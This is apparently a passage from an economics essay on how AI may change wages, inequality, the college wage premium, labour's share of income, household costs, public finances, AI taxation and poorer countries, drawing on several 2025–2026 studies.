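A forecast that AI will do half of all tasks by 2035 and that output will triple would imply growth of 13 percent a year for nine years. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI work is unlimited, output can double if displaced workers do nothing and quadruple if they all move to the remaining tasks. Tripling output therefore requires half of them to move and enough equipment for everyone. But only about a third of tasks are cognitive, so robots would also have to do about a quarter of today's hands-on tasks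 by 2035. Without those robots, output would rise to about 1.9 times its current level, or 7 percent a year, even if half of the displaced workers moved.

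## Who gains and who loses

Faster growth doesn't help everyone equally. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI lowers cognitive workers' pay and raises other workers' pay. This narrows the gap between the two groups, because cognitive workers earn more to begin with. But workers as a whole receive a smaller share of total income, so the gap between people who live on wages and people who own capital grows.

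### Graduates and other workers

The college wage premium is how much more graduates earn than other workers. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz 2025) traces it in the United States back to 1914. It shrank in the first half of the 20th century, rose strongly between 1980 and 2015, and then stayed flat. Katz attributes the rise to computers, which increased demand for graduates while growth in their supply slowed. Higher returns to education explain 75 percent of the increase in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33 percent of the increase from 2000 to 2023. Even a large fall in the premium would therefore leave much of today's inequality in place.

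The college wage premium now seems to be falling. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that graduates earned about 87 percent more than other workers in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026 (Marginal Revolution, *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, 2026). Slower pay growth in the occupations most exposed to AI, where many graduates work, accounts for about 28 percent of the fall. The calculation does not show that AI caused the slower growth, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who posted it, doubts that it did. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that wages in highly exposed jobs fell by 4.9 percent relative to wages in barely exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment.

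*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares pay before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using occupations with little exposure to AI as a control. In exposed occupations, each extra year of schooling had raised pay by about 7.5 percent. After the release, that gain shrank by about half a percentage point, or roughly 2 percent of pay over a four-year degree. An extra year of experience became more valuable early in a career and less valuable after 25 years. The paper suggests that AI supplies much of what people learn in school but not the judgement they acquire through practice.

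However, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that real hourly earnings rose by about 2.6 percent for graduates in exposed occupations, while the job losses fell on young workers without a degree. Part of the disagreement may come from changes in who still has a job, since average pay rises when lower-paid beginners leave.

The college wage premium also stopped rising years before AI could do much office work. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* describes research by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, who conclude that employers have found it easier to replace graduates with other workers. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) argues that new technologies need skilled workers at first and fewer as the technologies age. Fewer new technologies appeared in the 2000s, and in their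 model the premium begins to fall in the 2010s. By that reasoning, a burst of new AI technologies could raise the premium again for a while.

The college premium can fall without skill losing value. Guanziroli, Jou and Rache (2026), in *Why is the College Premium Falling*, found that the return to skill in Brazil rose by 24 percent over 16 years, while the premium fell because a larger share of graduates came from newer, lower-ranked universities. The premium is also a poor measure of the gap between cognitive and hands-on pay, since nurses and teachers have degrees too. So far, AI probably explains only a small part of the change in the American figures.

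### When AI makes jobs easier

AI can also change relative pay by letting less skilled people do jobs that used to be too hard for them. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, and study it alongside augmentation, which makes everyone faster at a task, and automation, which gives the task to a machine.

They rate workers' skills and the skills that tasks require on a seven-step scale. A worker one step short of a requirement is about 4 percent less productive at the task, and the penalty grows with the square of the gap. The table applies their formula to a task whose requirement AI lowers by one step, the most common change in their middle scenario.

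| Worker's shortfall before AI | Productivity before | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 step | 96 | 100 | 4% |
| 2 steps | 84 | 96 | 14% |
| 3 steps | 67 | 84 | 25% |

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the penalty using a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and measures their manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. They had language models judge how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each of 19,530 job tasks, then simulated how people would change occupations and how wages would adjust.

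In the middle scenario, average wages end up 28 percent higher, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent. It falls by 13 percent if AI progresses slowly and 33 percent if it progresses rapidly. Nearly all of the fall in inequality comes from simplification, without which inequality would rise slightly. But simplification alone lowers average wages by 3 percent, because people learn less in easier jobs. The rise in average wages comes from augmentation and automation.

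Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills lose the least. In the language models' ratings, AI simplifies repair, maintenance and installation less than almost anything else, so these trades remain hard to enter while office jobs become easier to enter. The total wage bill rises by about half in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance, and it shrinks in office support. Cleaning and maintenance workers get the largest raises of any group, but fewer people do the work.

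Some evidence supports the idea that AI simplifies work. In several experiments, AI helped less skilled workers most. Since 2022, employers have also asked for less specialised expertise in job advertisements for the occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify. But simplification helps a worker only if the employer still wants a person to do the task. If an AI system writes reports for $1, as in the earlier example, it hardly matters that more people could now write one. AI automates only 22 percent of tasks in the middle scenario, but the more it does by itself, the less its help to weaker workers will reduce inequality.

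The model's assumption about demand also differs from the one behind most forecasts about plumbers. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 1.57, so customers readily switch to whatever AI makes cheaper. An elasticity below one would favour hands-on workers more, but a version of the model with several elasticities, one of them 0.9, gives similar results for inequality.

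The gain in average wages is much less certain than the fall in inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of training workers and reorganising work around AI, inequality still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. They based these costs on how people used AI in 2024, so the costs have probably fallen since. Their model leaves out unemployment and the income of business owners and investors.

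### Licensed workers, helpers and owners

The pay gap between graduates and other workers could narrow while the gap within hands-on work widens. In the earlier example economy, with 16 workers in protected trades and 50 in open jobs, 17 displaced office workers all take open jobs. Pay in the protected trades then rises relative to pay in open jobs, by 34 percent if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is one and by 16 percent if it is two. Licensed electricians might therefore gain on accountants while cleaners fall further behind electricians.

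AI guidance could shift some of that gain from licence holders to firm owners. In the earlier example, a guided helper takes an hour and a half to do a plumber's one-hour job. If plumbers earn $50 an hour, using the helper saves $12 per job. A firm with one licensed plumber and five helpers can complete about three of these jobs an hour, saving about $40 an hour. If many firms compete in this way, customers get most of that saving. If few firms have a licence holder who can supervise, the owners keep it, and licensed plumbers who work for a wage may find less work.

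Owners and employees also have to divide any gain from higher repair prices, while a self-employed plumber receives both shares. Suppose a firm with five plumbers takes in $900,000 a year. It spends $375,000 on their pay and benefits and $400,000 on everything else, and the owner keeps $125,000. A 10 percent price increase then brings in another $90,000. If rival firms are trying to hire the plumbers, the whole sum may go to them as a 24 percent raise. If the plumbers have no other job options, the owner's income could rise by 72 percent.

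The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to workers' loss of bargaining power, including the decline of unions and a lower real minimum wage, and very little of it to technology. That seems too strong a claim to extend to AI, since displacement itself weakens workers' bargaining position. But differences in bargaining power help explain why scarcity might benefit some hands-on workers more than others. Electricians can currently get a raise by changing employers, whereas care workers' pay in the United States has lagged even though their employment is growing fast.

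### How wages can rise while labour's share falls

Labour's share is the part of total income that goes to workers, so the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 45 percent, average wages still rise as long as output per worker grows by more than a third.

Hands-on workers can do well even if the average doesn't rise. Suppose nobody changes jobs and output grows by half:

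| Group | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | 36 | 20 | −44% |
| Hands-on workers | 24 | 40 | +67% |
| Owners of capital | 40 | 90 | +125% |
| Total | 100 | 150 | +50% |

Labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 40 percent, and the average wage has not changed. Hands-on workers earn two thirds more, but they have also fallen behind the owners of capital.

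Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share usually raises wages. Automating a task takes it away from workers, which lowers their share of income, but it also raises output per worker. With plenty of capital per worker, the gain in output outweighs the fall in share. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling capital and labour doubles output, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Further automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

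Researchers estimate that the labour share of income is still above the level at which wages would be highest in all twelve rich countries they studied. In the United States, cutting the share by 1 percent, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, would raise wages by 2.4 percent. By their calculation, the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

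The theorem is more convincing than these estimates. To calculate how automation affects output, Autor and Kausik use the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars or euros. This implies that automation would not change output in an economy with one dollar of capital per hour. This reference point is arbitrary, and the estimates depend on it. If it were $1,000 and the elasticity stayed the same, the American estimate would have the opposite sign.

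Autor and Kausik note other limits to their argument. If labour's share of income falls because firms gain market power rather than because of automation, wages fall too. Higher average wages can hide losses in some sectors, and wealth inequality grows unless workers own much of the capital. They cite Norway as an example of sharing capital income, since its state fund invests oil profits in a way that plausibly benefits most citizens.

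In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) show that automation's effect on wages depends on investment. In their model of the European Union, automation lowers labour's share of income by about 4.5 percentage points. If firms can rent as much capital as they want, wages still rise by 2.8 percent and capital income rises by 23 percent. If the amount of capital is fixed, the same automation lowers wages by 9 to 10 percent. As in the models of hands-on wages, a fall in labour's share is therefore more dangerous for workers when automation outpaces investment.

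### What different households buy

A household's standard of living depends on prices as well as pay. Suppose pay for hands-on work rises by 40 percent over some years. Wages make up three quarters of the cost of care and repairs, so the prices of these services rise by 30 percent. Digital and office services, such as software, tax advice and online tutoring, become 80 percent cheaper, and other prices stay the same.

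Two families each spend $60,000 a year. The first, which has small children and an old house, spends $18,000 on care and repairs and $3,000 on digital and office services. The second spends $3,000 on care and repairs and $9,000 on digital and office services. The same purchases now cost the first family $63,000 and the second $53,700. The table shows how each family's real income changes, depending on whether its pay follows wages for hands-on work.

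| | Mostly care and repairs | Mostly digital and office services |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises with hands-on pay | +33% | +56% |
| Income stays the same | −5% | +12% |

In this example, the source of a family's income matters more than what the family buys. Even an electrician's family with high child-care bills does much better than a family with inexpensive tastes and a fixed income. The calculation assumes that families keep buying the same things, so it slightly overstates the loss and understates the gains. A family can postpone a new kitchen, for instance, but can't easily go without care for a two-year-old.

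Retired people who need help at home are probably the most at risk. If their pensions rise with average consumer prices, cheap software can hold down the pension increase while the price of care climbs. Parents in office jobs could find that their pay no longer covers childcare. If an analyst's pay falls from $35 to $20 an hour while a childminder's price rises from $20 to $26, the analyst earns less than it costs to have one child looked after. The analyst may then stay at home with the child, and the family loses that income.

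### Public services and the tax base

Governments pay for much hands-on work, and much of the money comes from taxes on wages. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that taxes on labour provide about three quarters of federal tax revenue in the United States. AI can therefore raise the cost of teachers and nurses while reducing the tax revenue that pays for them.

Bastani and colleagues found that pay makes up 78 percent of the value that public services produce in the European Union, compared with 46 percent in the private sector, so rising wages make public services relatively expensive. They also found that governments there tax labour income at an average of 37 percent and capital income at 19.6 percent, so tax revenue falls by €17.40 when €100 of income moves from workers to owners of capital.

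In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 percent of public-service tasks, and output grows by at least 12 percent. The table shows how the deficit changes, as a percentage of output, if tax rates stay the same.

| Amount of public services | Lost tax base | Spending on services | Change in deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows demand, up 11.3% | +0.79 | +0.09 | +0.87 |
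| Up 7.3% | | | 0 |
| Unchanged | +0.91 | −2.45 | −1.54 |

Growth can fund existing schools and hospitals with money left over, but not all the extra services that richer households would want, unless governments raise taxes or cut other spending. If services expand to meet demand, the deficit grows in every member state, by between 0.41 points in Luxembourg and 1.43 points in Slovakia. The differences mostly reflect how much more heavily each country taxes labour than capital.

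The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 points in this scenario, mainly because wages rise by only 2.8 percent. If pay in public services rose by 30 percent relative to private-sector prices and nobody automated the services, the effect would add about 1.2 points to spending, according to the formula that Bastani and colleagues use. If AI instead eventually lowered teachers' pay along with that of other graduates, schools would cost less, but governments would collect less income tax.

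In this model, the deficit grows by 0.92 points if public services automate as fast as the private sector. Automation makes each service cheaper, but it also makes the economy larger, which increases demand for services, and all of the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. AI that makes teachers and doctors more productive without replacing them reduces the deficit. Agrawal and Fox (2026) likewise conclude in *The Smarter State* that savings for American state and local governments depend heavily on labour-intensive services such as schools.

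Foreign ownership widens the deficit further. If investors outside the EU own all the new capital and pay tax at home, the deficit grows by 2.9 points even if public services don't expand. If countries tax the capital where firms use it, the deficit grows by 0.8 points when services expand with demand and 0.2 points when they don't.

Governments could also raise pensions and other cash benefits only in line with prices. This would save about 2 percent of output, more than enough to cover the 0.87 points, but the cost would fall on people with fixed incomes, including pensioners who need care. The model assumes full employment, so it probably understates the pressure on budgets if many displaced workers need benefits.

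### Taxing AI and subsidising manual work

One proposal is to tax AI and use tax policy to encourage hands-on work. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* makes a case for this that depends on whether cognitive or manual workers earn more. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka assume that a government wants to redistribute income but can observe only people's earnings, not their abilities. If it taxes high earners too heavily, they will work less and collect the same support as low earners.

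While cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the government should subsidise AI. AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, which narrows a gap that the government would otherwise have to close with taxes. Once manual workers earn more, AI widens the gap, so the government should tax it. The government should then also subsidise additional manual work, because a larger supply of that work lowers manual pay. Even with this subsidy, plumbers would still pay for part of the support that displaced office workers receive. Adding a basic income doesn't change these conclusions.

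By this reasoning, a tax on AI would be premature in 2026. American construction workers still earn less per hour on average than people in professional services, and most care workers earn far less. The paper also assumes that nobody can switch between the two types of work. In practice, displaced workers who move into the trades would narrow the pay gap, so paying for apprenticeships might achieve more than subsidising people who are already qualified.

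Another argument for taxing AI is that existing taxes favour machines. At the EU's average rates, a worker who would do a job for €63 after tax costs a firm €100. A machine's owner who wants €70 after tax can charge €87. The firm chooses the machine, though the worker would be cheaper if neither paid tax. This is a good reason to bring the two tax rates closer together, but governments could do that by cutting taxes on wages instead of adding a special tax on AI.

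Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now because they would discourage investment. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no part in the work.) Such taxes could also hurt workers, since wages in many of the models above depend on there being enough equipment. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) finds that the best tax on robots is zero under its main assumptions, although it studies automation that displaces unskilled workers rather than office workers. A tax on AI would also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run a chatbot or a weather forecast, and a firm can rent them abroad.

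Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax consumption, including AI services that households buy, and exempt AI that businesses use in production. They would also tax economic rents, the profits beyond what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, such as profits from a monopoly or a unique dataset. These taxes would discourage investment less, but rents are difficult to identify. A consumption tax also takes a larger share of poorer households' income, because they spend more of it, so governments would have to return some of the revenue to them. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing AI's own accumulation of resources may become necessary if AI systems eventually run companies and reinvest most of what they earn.

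A robot tax would also benefit hands-on workers at their customers' expense. It would raise the limit that the cost of robots puts on plumbers' and carers' pay, which would protect that pay for longer, but families and governments would pay more for repairs and care.

### Poorer countries

Countries that export office services could experience the Baumol effect in reverse. Suppose call-centre workers earn $8 an hour from foreign clients, and local repair firms have to match that to keep their staff. If AI pushes call-centre pay down to $5, repair workers' pay may fall to $5 too. A repair worker would then have to work 40 hours instead of 25 to buy a $200 imported phone, though repair work itself hasn't changed. Countries that buy more office services than they sell would gain from the lower prices, especially if cheap AI provides medical advice or teaching that few people could previously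 afford.

The first losses may fall on people who are well off by local standards. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) finds that salaried graduates in India earn about 22 percent more in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Disadvantaged castes are largely absent from these jobs, so they have less to lose directly, but AI could close this route to better pay before many of them can take it.

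If pay for hands-on work rises in rich countries, more nurses and electricians will want to move there. They would earn more and could send money home, and their arrival would hold down pay for that work in the rich country. The country they left would have fewer trained workers, so care and repairs could become more expensive there even as other wages fell. Remotely operated robots might let some people sell hands-on work abroad without emigrating, but only until the robots no longer need an operator.
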